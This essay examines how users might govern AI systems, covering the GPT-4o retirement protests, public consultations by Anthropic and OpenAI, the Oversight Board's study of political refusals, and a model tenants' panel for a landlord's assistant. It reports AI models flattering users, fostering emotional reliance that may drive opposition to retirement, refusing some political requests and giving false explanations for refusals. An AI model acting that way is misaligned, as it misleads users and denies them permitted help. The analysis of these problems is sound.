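Volunteers who write and moderate a site are a small fraction of those who read it, and they may want different things from other readers. The Foundation intended the summaries for people who struggle with long technical articles, perhaps because they are still learning the language. Very few of them are likely to join a discussion among experienced editors. The trial would have reached only readers who opted in. By stopping it, the editors protected readers from some errors but also prevented anyone from learning whether the intended readers wanted summaries.

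The editors have a strong reply: readers who can't follow the full article are also the least able to notice when its summary is wrong. That justifies checking the summaries before the trial, but it doesn't justify refusing ever to hold one. Editors could have checked a few hundred summaries and published the error rate. If it had been low, a two-week trial for volunteers would have been hard to oppose.

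The Stack Exchange dispute affected two groups that took no part in it: newcomers whom a moderator might wrongly suspend and readers who might rely on a false answer. The company spoke for the newcomers and the strikers spoke for the readers, though each also had its own interests. The agreement dealt with both wrongful suspensions and false answers better than either the company's policy or the moderators' earlier practice had.

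The German editors found a fair compromise over Media Viewer in 2014. They wanted it off by default, but any reader could turn it on. The same arrangement would have suited r/FamilyMedicine, where moderators could have hidden the AI answers by default and let each member turn them back on.

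## What chatbot users have been able to change: GPT-4o and public consultations

In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT had used by default for 15 months, and restored it for paying users within days because so many of them objected. It removed the model again in February 2026 despite a second protest. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic have also asked members of the public how their models should behave, in exercises with about 1,000 people each. The companies set the topics for these exercises, whereas the protesters chose their own complaint, but in every case the company could refuse what people asked for.

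### Removed and restored

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT at the same time. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed out that users got no notice period. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations opened in the new model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch.

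Many users were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Others had lost a tool they worked with. Users gathered under the hashtag #keep4o on X and filled a Reddit question-and-answer session held by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

On 8 August Altman announced that ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, could keep using GPT-4o. In a post that Willison reproduces, he added that OpenAI would watch usage as it considered how long to offer older models. Four days later the company put GPT-4o back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if it ever removed the model again, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. People with free accounts did not get it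 back.

Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people. Users had leverage because they could take their business elsewhere and hurt OpenAI's reputation. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to people cancelling, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did. The concession also required less of OpenAI than Reddit's moderators had asked of Reddit in 2023, because OpenAI was still running GPT-4o for outside developers and only had to keep offering it to subscribers.

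### Fifteen days' notice

Even after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, users who selected it did not always get it. In September 2025 the company began routing some sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model, regardless of the user's choice, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. Somebody who paid for GPT-4o because they found it comforting could therefore be moved to another model when they most wanted that support.

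OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers preferred its warmth and needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming. It had since given newer models more personality and let users adjust their tone. According to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

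That was 15 days' notice. Altman had never said how many days "plenty" meant, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken the promise. TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again* describes a second backlash, but OpenAI kept to its date. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, found people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

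Outside developers could keep using some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI is removing these too. It removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT on 17 February, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), published on 20 October, OpenAI will remove the model from the interface entirely on 14 January 2027. That gives businesses that build on it at least 12 weeks to prepare, much longer than ChatGPT's subscribers had.

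Some supporters have changed their demand. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a 7 October proposal that OpenAI publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its retired models. The proposal did not include a request for the training data or methods. With the weights, users could run GPT-4o without OpenAI's permission and at no expense to the company. But OpenAI could no longer correct or withdraw the model, which is a serious objection if the model is harmful.

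A similar dispute is now under way over ChatGPT's older voice features. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) says OpenAI announced on 10 November that it would retire them on 11 December. The petitioners accept the replacement but want to choose between the two, partly for accessibility. They got 31 days' notice, twice as much as GPT-4o's users, but OpenAI alone again decided the notice period.

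### How many people cared

ChatGPT has so many users that even 0.1% of them is a lot of people. An anonymous article, *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App*, puts the figure at about 800,000 people a day. This is a rough estimate, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of people.

The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among the people who could use it. After August 2025 only paying users could select the model, but OpenAI calculated the figure as a share of all users. If one user in 20 pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of paying users. Some other paying users may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because OpenAI kept switching them to another model. But a person can pick an old model out of habit, so daily use doesn't show how upset anyone would be to lose it.

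The public protest was much smaller. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the #keep4o hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, from only 6,270 accounts. Even if all of those people used GPT-4o daily, they would be less than 1% of the estimated 800,000. The protest was widely spread, with posts in 38 languages, but as with Facebook's voters, we can't tell from their number what the majority who didn't post thought.

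The posts are more useful for showing why people objected. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user ran a creative business with GPT-4o, and another had named their GPT-4o companion Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other model.

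Lai also tested whether losing the choice turned private grief into a political complaint. Of the 31 posts with strongly coercive wording, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Lai treats this as only suggestive because there were so few such posts. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since saying that a company "forced" a change is already close to complaining about rights.

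Wu counted 27,560 posts that made a specific demand. The most common demand, made in 46% of them, was that OpenAI explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility for the effects. Another 42% asked it to keep or restore GPT-4o. About 12% wanted fairer transitions, including reasonable notice and adequate replacements, and only 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. These percentages are approximate, because a language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts and Wu has not finished checking the results. But they suggest that OpenAI could have met many of the demands without running GPT-4o indefinitely.

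### When users want something that may harm them

GPT-4o is a harder case for user control than a privacy policy or a moderator's tools, because what people loved about it was close to what worried its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. It later listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

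In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. They alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had drawn their son away from his family and given him information about suicide methods. These are one side's claims, and one case isn't enough to tell how often a model does harm. But the possible harm is grave enough that a company could reasonably act before it had good statistics.

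The users' argument starts from the fact that most of them are adults who were using a legal product in private. A novelist who drafts dialogue with GPT-4o puts nobody at risk. A lonely person who feels calmer after talking to it may know that it is software, and may have nobody else to talk to at night. Many protesters resented being called addicted or deluded, and about 13% of the posts with a demand objected to such labels. OpenAI also benefits from running fewer models, so users had some reason to distrust its judgment about what was good for them.

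Critics answer that the users' preference may be a product of the flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of the safety of successive GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, a vote among its users would partly measure how well the model had pleased them. The people it had harmed most would be badly represented, since some might be too unwell to vote and others might be dead. Their relatives would have no vote if only users could take part.

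This is a good reason for caution about such a vote, but it isn't decisive, because the same reasoning would discredit every protest by people who like a product. Users' enthusiasm for GPT-4o doesn't prove that it helped or harmed them. Comparing how similar people fared over time after keeping or losing access would give better evidence. Researchers might have been able to do this when the model was suddenly removed in August 2025, and they could also have tested whether losing it was itself harmful. Several people in Lai's sample wrote that they were grieving.

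OpenAI's behaviour doesn't fully fit either side. The reasons it gave for the retirement in January 2026 were low usage and better replacements, not safety. If it thought GPT-4o was too dangerous for vulnerable people, it is hard to justify selling it to subscribers for another six months, even with the most sensitive conversations sent to other models. But safety can't excuse the short notice if OpenAI thought the model was safe enough. The company may have been unsure, which would be understandable, but users couldn't challenge its reasoning about safety because it didn't give them any.

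The result would also have depended on who could vote. GPT-4o's daily users would almost certainly have voted to keep it. In a vote of all ChatGPT users, most would have had no stake in the matter, and the model's daily users would have fallen far short of a quorum like Facebook's 30% even if all of them had voted. A majority vote gives someone who never used the model the same weight as someone who talked to it every night. Giving nightly users more weight would be fairer in one way, but the critics distrust the strong attachment that would justify it.

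Some parts of the decision affect safety much more than others. A vote by other users is a poor way to decide whether to send a suicidal teenager's messages to a more careful model. Users could more safely decide whether ChatGPT must tell people when it switches models, or what form they can save their old conversations in. The length of the notice period falls in between, because more notice gives people time to adjust but also keeps a possibly harmful model running longer.

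### A constitution written by the public

Companies have also invited the public to influence a model before anyone protested. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how to govern technology, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its model Claude with a written list of principles, and the experiment tested what would happen if ordinary people wrote the list.

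About 1,000 American adults took part, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied the first statements, and participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each.

Polis groups people by how they vote, so it can find statements that every group supports. It found two groups, though they agreed on most things. The organisers removed irrelevant and hateful statements, merged repetitive ones and rewrote the popular ones as instructions for a model. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced, objective answers and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

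Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on the company's. For each, a model compared possible answers against the written principles, and its choices became training data. The two models scored about the same on tests of mathematics and general knowledge and had similar political leanings, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. But the public's model showed less bias in nine categories, including age and disability, on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

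The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into a working model without making it less capable. The bias result is encouraging, but the experiment had only one model of each kind, so it doesn't show which principles made the difference. Because the organisers looked for agreement, the constitution left out the statements that split the two groups, even though people have the most reason to care who decides such questions. One of these disputes was over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty.

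Anthropic followed the participants' wishes fairly closely, but in a research model that it did not offer as a product. In March 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants could not require Anthropic to adopt any of the principles.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's exercise concerned a document it actually uses, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) appeared on 27 August, less than three weeks after the company restored GPT-4o. The exercise had five steps:

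1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English.
2. Each person read between 5 and 20 prompts on contested subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI had chosen the prompts.
3. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, so that OpenAI could see where its rules and the participants disagreed.
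4. Researchers, and separately a language model, drafted changes to the Model Spec that would narrow the largest gaps.
5. OpenAI's staff reviewed the drafts and decided which to adopt.

On average, participants agreed with the language model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is weaker support for the Model Spec than it appears because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched participants' views whatever the document contained. OpenAI could have checked this by having the model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement fell.

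OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) sets out what happened to three of the proposals:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, even about a particular politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Declined | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
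| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but needed more research and safeguards |

The participants and OpenAI differed on erotica mainly over timing. OpenAI was still working on a version of ChatGPT for adults in January 2026. They disagreed in substance about tailored political content, and OpenAI had the better argument. Participants judged one conversation at a time, as if they were the person asking. Targeted propaganda endangers the people who receive it, and nobody had asked the participants to imagine being one of them.

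OpenAI acknowledges this weakness, noting that people judged erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or emotional reliance. It also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that it understood their views. It worries that people will find a process with so many automated steps hard to follow, and so may not see it as legitimate.

GPT-4o wrote one of the four answers to each prompt, so participants could say whether they liked its answers. But the survey had no question about whether OpenAI should keep the model, even though thousands of people were demanding that it do so in the month the results came out.

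The newest follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), turned the participants' reasons into checklists of what a good answer should do. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued, and its checklist included warning the manager about the legal risks. To test the checklists, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking better, at about 75%, because individuals often disagree with one another.

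The researchers published the data as a tool for studying disagreement and stressed that the checklists represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They also made a shorter version of each list, with at most four compatible criteria, but warn that these versions often reflect the participants' dominant views. Anthropic's experiment had the same limitation, since a list made from points of agreement leaves out minority views.

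### Who could say no

| | Who took part | Who chose the subject | Who could reject the result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o protest, 2025 | Anyone who complained or cancelled | Users | OpenAI | Paying users kept the model for six more months |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Anthropic and its partner, though participants added statements | Anthropic | A research model, and later one principle for Claude |
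| Collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI | OpenAI | At least one clarification of the Model Spec |

None of these results was binding. The two consultations reach only level 1 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. In practice, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. They consider public feedback, among other things.

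The consultations had an advantage over the protest because their organisers recruited people who would never have joined a campaign, so a few thousand determined users could not dominate. This recruitment was close to the random survey that Facebook needed in 2012. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic chose people purely at random, but both got a broader range of people than a hashtag campaign attracts.

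Because participants were recruited from the general public, few had a personal stake in the answers. One of OpenAI's prompts was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. People who live there, few of whom read English, were very unlikely to have judged the replies. The same problem arises with any particular deployment. A housing association's tenants have a strong interest in whether its assistant reports their money troubles, but a survey about a model's general behaviour would not cover this and would probably not reach any of them.

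OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt public proposals about rules that rank higher in its ordering of instructions. The public therefore has its best chance of changing the defaults near the bottom, which an operator such as the housing association can override.

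## Adapting these mechanisms to a deployed AI system

During 2026 several members of Meta's Oversight Board urged AI companies to accept similar bodies, but no AI company has publicly agreed. Their proposals mainly concern developers such as Anthropic, but many people use AI through an assistant that a bank, employer or landlord has built on a developer's model. These operators could give their users a binding say over some of the assistant's settings. They could not simply copy Meta's Board, because conversations with the assistant are private and a single instruction can change all its replies.

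### What the Board's members propose

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that AI needs legislation and that companies should meanwhile look for stronger ways to govern themselves. The next month, Oversight Board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026) gave a detailed answer in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They want overseers from many parts of the world who can make some binding decisions and whose advice the company must answer in public. The company must not be able to choose the members, dismiss them over a ruling or take back their funding. The overseers should apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience, and should publish their decisions with reasons.

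Meta's Oversight Board only partly meets these conditions. Yoshino and Lemos count Meta's community standards among the rules a company can commit to in advance, but Meta rewrote them in January 2025 without asking the Board. They also count international human rights law. Meta can't rewrite that law, though it can reject advice based on it.

Anthropic already has an independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to hold the company to its mission. Directors appointed by the trust now form a majority of Anthropic's board. Yoshino and Lemos call the trust innovative, but object that its governing agreement is secret, that its trustees serve only one-year terms and that shareholders have little-understood powers to override the trust.

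The trust also has a different purpose from Meta's Board. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?*, Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino (2026) discussed why AI companies prefer to talk about constitutions and corporate governance. Klonick pointed out that Meta's Board deals with users' right to speak, whereas the trust deals with the safety of humanity. A company could do well at protecting humanity and still give individual users no way to complain about an answer.

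Nossel addresses that gap in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*. She credits Anthropic with writing down its values in a constitution for Claude that runs to about 80 pages. But she finds that the document treats safety as a set of directions to the model and gives users no rights, appeals or outside review. She calls it "closer to a mission statement than a constitution". She wants clear rules, notice and an explanation when a decision materially affects someone, and a way to contest harmful answers, unexplained refusals and repeated errors. These protections would cover everyone the model might affect, whether or not they use it.

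*AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board, goes further towards involving users. It proposes several layers of oversight, in which "user councils" would work alongside expert boards, campaign groups and university laboratories, but it doesn't explain how a council would choose its members or what it could decide. It admits that Meta's Board has too many lawyers and needs more everyday users "from Quito to Dhaka". It also proposes an industry-wide fund, so that no overseer would depend on the company it oversees.

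### What the Board found when it tested AI models

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, its first study of large language models (LLMs). Researchers asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers, satirical poems and opinions about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers sent every request from Australia, repeating each one five times because a model can answer the same question differently, and collected 13,524 replies.

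The models refused 14% of the requests for a critical flyer or poem about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% for the permissive places and 59% for the restrictive ones. When asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups.

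The study doesn't show why this happens. The models may have picked up the pattern from their training data, or companies may have trained them to be cautious about requests that could put someone in danger. The study covered only ten places and used only English, and companies change their models often. Still, the 20-percentage-point gap is large, and no individual user could have found it. Some models refused to write a flyer about Xi Jinping, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders, and then wrote one about Donald Trump or King Charles III. A person who saw only the refusal would probably have believed the explanation.

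The Board's researchers warn that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, even when the model sounds sure. This complicates Nossel's proposal that Claude explain why it has refused a political question and whether it could have been less restrictive. An explanation that users could rely on would have to come from the company, which knows what instructions the model received.

The Oversight Board asked AI companies to disclose government requests that affect their models, tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer, and give business customers proper documentation. Its follow-up, *An Export We Don’t Want*, also called for continuous oversight by independent experts.

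### How AI companies have responded

AI companies have so far said very little about the Oversight Board's study. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* reports that the Associated Press emailed several of them and got no immediate reply. The Board has no formal way to influence the companies whose models it tested, and according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, no company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it.

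Yoshino had already tried to recruit other technology companies to the Board and described "one door slammed in our face after another". He says they refused because they saw the Board as under Meta's control and worried about confidentiality, expected Meta to get the credit, and could read the Board's published opinions for free. Klonick added that people at TikTok and YouTube had considered boards of their own, but their companies' reputations were not suffering as Meta's had in 2018. Yoshino regretfully predicts that AI companies won't create such a body until they have a comparable crisis.

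The leaders of several AI companies have instead called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) welcomed these calls in September, citing posts by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among others. It requires that evaluators keep control of what they publish, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. These are good safeguards for measuring a model's dangers, but users don't choose the evaluators, and the evaluators don't decide how the model should treat users.

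On 1 October, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to the people building AI, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The letter treats the need for oversight as common ground and its design as the problem. Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compared four other open letters on AI published since July and found that all of them called for independent oversight, though relatively few people had signed more than one.

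A voluntary promise by an AI company may not last. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train or deploy models until it had adequate safety measures. Just Security reports that the company largely removed this commitment in February 2026, and that its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is a serious reason, because a careful company that falls behind may have less influence over how others behave. But a company could use the same argument to drop any promise to users that costs it money.

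### How far Meta's example carries

All these Board members have a stake in the idea. The Board wants to work with other companies, partly because that could bring in money, and people who have spent years on an institution tend to think well of it. But they are frank about the Board's faults. Yoshino says that if the Board were starting today, Meta would not be its only funder, and the Board wrote in its five-year review that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

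Yoshino's account of the Hun Sen case is the best evidence that a binding promise can hold when keeping it puts the company at risk. After the Board ordered Meta to take down Hun Sen's video, its members waited anxiously, because the Cambodian prime minister could have expelled Facebook from the country. Meta complied. But Yoshino also thinks the Board's recommendations have had more effect than its binding rulings, many of which corrected obvious mistakes that Meta had missed. If so, the Board has been most influential where Meta was free to refuse. This may be because persuasion works better than orders, or because Meta accepted the advice it found tolerable.

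Critics outside the Board have been much harsher. After Meta overhauled its rules, a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and other groups urged the members to resign together because the company had "abandoned any pretense of oversight" (Engadget, *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*). Yoshino responds to critics in general by asking what they are comparing the Board with. He has seen no evidence that it has delayed regulation, and he thinks a small view into Meta's operations is better than none.

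That is a fair argument that an expert board is better than nothing. But the board doesn't give users control, because they neither choose its members nor decide its cases. If an AI company copied the design in full, its users would have something like a court to rule on disputes, but they might still want a vote.

A user council has the advantage that its members know what the product is like to use. A tenant who has tried to report a broken boiler in Somali through a landlord's AI system knows how well that works, and a professor of constitutional law doesn't. The idea probably suits a small operator such as a landlord better than a large developer, because the tenants all deal with the same landlord. Claude's users around the world have little in common, and it's hard to imagine a council of 30 people that could represent them.

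### How an assistant differs from a platform

When Facebook removes a post, the person who wrote it can show it to others and ask whether the decision was fair. Conversations with an assistant are private, so two tenants who got different answers to the same question would find out only if they compared them, and a man whose neighbour complained about him to the assistant might never learn of it. Publishing the conversations would be a bad solution because people tell assistants about their debts and illnesses. To check the assistant's answers, a community would need test conversations, like those in the Board's July study, or an auditor with access to the records.

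A ruling on a single case also achieves less with an AI assistant than on a platform. When Meta's Board restores a post, it stays up. If a similar board ordered an assistant to answer a question it had refused, the user would probably have found the answer elsewhere by then, and the assistant might still refuse the next person who asked. A single ruling can still put right a missed repair, but power over the assistant's settings matters far more, because if 20,000 tenants each have ten conversations a year, changing one instruction affects 200,000 conversations.

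Most users of an assistant supply no labour they could withhold. Reddit needed its moderators and X needs people to rate Community Notes, but a landlord's assistant would still work if every tenant were angry with it. However, if the tenants all telephoned instead of using it, the landlord would lose the staff savings that were presumably the reason for buying it.

Finally, the developer and the law limit what an operator can promise, and the operator may not control even the settings that appear to be its own. The Oversight Board warns that a business may find it much harder to override a restriction built into a model than to add its own rules. Before anyone votes, an operator should therefore list what it can't promise.

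### A worked example: three settings for 20,000 tenants

This design is illustrative, and its figures are invented unless they come from an earlier case. A housing association, larger than the one imagined at the start, has 20,000 tenants and runs an assistant built on another company's model. It is willing to give up some control so that tenants trust the assistant enough to report problems early. A randomly selected panel of 200 tenants makes the collective decisions.

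| Setting | Who decides | What the association must do | What it can't promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and language | Each tenant, with the panel choosing the default tone | Honour each tenant's choice and support every language that 100 tenants prefer | A tone that the developer forbids or that misleads tenants about their position |
| Reporting tenancy breaches | The panel, for what tenants reveal about themselves; an appeals body, for accusations against others | Pass nothing on without consent, unless the panel has made an exception | Silence in an emergency or where the law requires disclosure |
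| Model version | The association, after tests chosen by the panel | Reject a new model that fails the tests | To keep a model that the developer withdraws |

Tone and language hardly need a vote. One tenant can get short answers in Polish without affecting a neighbour who prefers long ones in English, so the association can bind itself to follow each person's choice. It is harder to decide which languages the association will pay to test and maintain. If 300 tenants speak Somali, they are 1.5% of the total and will have about three seats on the panel, so the other 197 members could easily vote to drop Somali to save money. A fixed rule, such as full support for any language that at least 100 tenants prefer, would protect them better. Tone also needs a limit, because people can love a tone that harms some of them, as the dispute over GPT-4o suggested. For example, a tenant facing eviction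 may like being told that everything will be fine, but the assistant should still explain how to get help.

Whether the assistant should report breaches is a much harder question. Suppose a tenant asks how to repair a door that his dog has chewed, in a building that bans pets. If the assistant reports the dog, he will probably not ask it for help again. But the association has a good argument for reporting some breaches. A tenant who illegally sublets a whole flat may be keeping it from a family on the waiting list, and that family would have no vote.

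The association could start with a rule that the assistant doesn't pass on anything tenants reveal about themselves without their consent. The panel could then make exceptions, perhaps for illegal subletting, but only if two thirds of its members agreed, or 134 of 200. It could remove an exception by a simple majority. This deliberately makes it easier to protect tenants than to expose them, because most people who vote for an exception won't expect it to catch them. The panel would have no say over how the assistant handles gas leaks or children in danger.

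A deliberate complaint about a neighbour is different, because the person making it wants the landlord to know, and it is the accused who needs protection. He should be told what he is accused of, have a chance to answer and get a decision from a person, even if he has never used the assistant or doesn't rent from the association. The association might withhold the complainant's name if there is a risk of violence. Something like Meta's Board would work well for appeals. Each case concerns particular facts, and a panel of 200 would be far too large, so three people not employed by the association could hear appeals and make rulings that bind it.

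The association can promise least about the model, because it will have to switch when its supplier withdraws the one it uses. OpenAI gave business customers at least 12 weeks' notice before ending access to GPT-4o. The panel could still decide what a replacement has to do. It might choose 500 typical questions in each main language and require the new model to answer them about as well as the old one. With that many questions, a fall from 90% to 85% correct would probably not be due to chance. If every available model failed, the association would have to send the affected questions to its staff until a model passed. It could avoid depending on the developer's timetable by running a model whose weights it holds, but it would then have to maintain that model itself.

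### Six thousand voters, sixty voters or a panel of 200

The association could let all its tenants vote instead. Under Facebook's 30% quorum, 6,000 of them would have to vote. At the rate of Facebook's highest-turnout vote, roughly 0.3%, between 60 and 70 would. Without a quorum, about 35 organised neighbours could form a majority and set the rules for everyone.

Turnout may well be higher among tenants than it was among Facebook's users, because each vote counts for more among 20,000 people than among 200 million, campaigners can knock on doors, and the decision concerns people's homes. Small groups can also be very committed. Almost a quarter of Stack Exchange's moderators joined their strike, though they were experienced volunteers with a strong grievance. But even at 20 times Facebook's best turnout, only about 1,300 of the 20,000 tenants would vote.

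A quorum can also reward opponents of a change for not voting. With a quorum of 6,000, a change succeeds if 5,000 tenants vote for it and 1,500 vote against it, but fails if the opponents don't vote, because turnout is then only 5,000. The result therefore depends on tactics as well as on what tenants want.

A random panel avoids these problems by consulting fewer people more carefully. The organiser draws names from the list of tenants, pays those who serve, and provides interpreters and childcare. Members hear arguments from the association and its critics, question both, and vote in secret. For a panel of 200, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. If 60% of the panel supports a rule, support among all tenants is probably between 53% and 67%.

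On a yes-or-no question, anything from 87 to 113 votes in favour is therefore compatible with either side having a majority among all tenants. The association could treat such a result as a tie and keep the existing setting. A panel of 50 would be cheaper, but its margin would be 14 points. To halve the margin from 7 points, the association would need about 800 members.

The calculation assumes that everyone the organiser picks takes part, which won't happen. Suppose tenants are evenly split over a rule, and 11.5% of its supporters accept the invitation compared with 8.5% of its opponents. On average the panel will support the rule by 57.5% to 42.5%, a larger error than the one from random sampling. Pay and childcare help because they attract people who aren't already angry. The organiser can also reserve seats by age, language and estate so that the panel resembles the tenants in those respects,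 though it may still differ in others.

Discussion also makes the figures harder to interpret, because members may persuade one another during the day, and a forceful speaker at one table can shift ten votes. Members will also know more than their neighbours by the end. Their final vote is best read as an estimate of what tenants would decide if they had all spent a day on the question, which may be quite different from what they think now. The organiser could also take a vote before the discussion and publish both results.

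The other 19,800 tenants may resent a decision they had no part in. They could have the right to demand a fresh panel by collecting, say, 1,000 signatures. Unlike Facebook's 7,000 comments, these signatures would lead to a new decision whatever the turnout.

### Finding proposals that both sides accept

The association could use bridging-based ranking, the method behind Community Notes, to choose proposals for the panel to vote on. The method favors proposals that people who usually disagree both rate well. For example, tenants who want strict enforcement and tenants who fear it might both like a proposal that the assistant warn people before they say anything it would report. The method needs many ratings from each person to identify who usually disagrees with whom, so a yes-or-no vote on each of three settings would provide far too few. If 200 members each rated 40 short proposals, the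 association would have 8,000 ratings.

As with Community Notes, either group can block a proposal, and the existing setting stays if no proposal succeeds. If an association started with automatic reporting, it would benefit from every deadlock because the reporting would continue, which is another reason to begin with the more private setting. The two groups might also share a prejudice, so no ranking should be able to remove the accused neighbour's right to answer.

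### Paying for the panel and checking the assistant

If the association paid each member £100 for a day, one meeting would cost £20,000, or £1 per tenant. Two meetings a year with interpreters, an organiser and an auditor might cost £100,000. That money comes from rent, and a tenant with a leaking roof could reasonably prefer to spend it on repairs. The association could save a good deal by calling a panel only when it wants to change a setting or when tenants demand one.

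Meta's trust protects the Oversight Board only until the trust's money runs out. The association could do somewhat better by placing three years of the panel's funding with an independent trustee and signing a contract to replace what the panel spends each year. If the association broke the contract, the panel could continue for three years while tenants fought the decision to stop paying.

The panel also needs to know whether the association follows its decisions. An auditor could hold hundreds of test conversations in which an invented tenant mentions losing her job, then check whether anything reached the arrears team. If the assistant leaked one conversation in 100, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching at least one leak. The auditor would need access to the association's internal systems, because the assistant's replies would not reveal a leak. The association should also publish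 every change to the assistant's standing instructions, except details that would help people abuse it.

The panel should choose the auditor. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that AI developers have a conflict of interest when they pick the people who check their safety. It suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose money if it misjudged the risk. Insurance might work for large accidents, but it would do little for a tenant whose landlord has learned about her debts, because her claim would be too small to worry an insurer.

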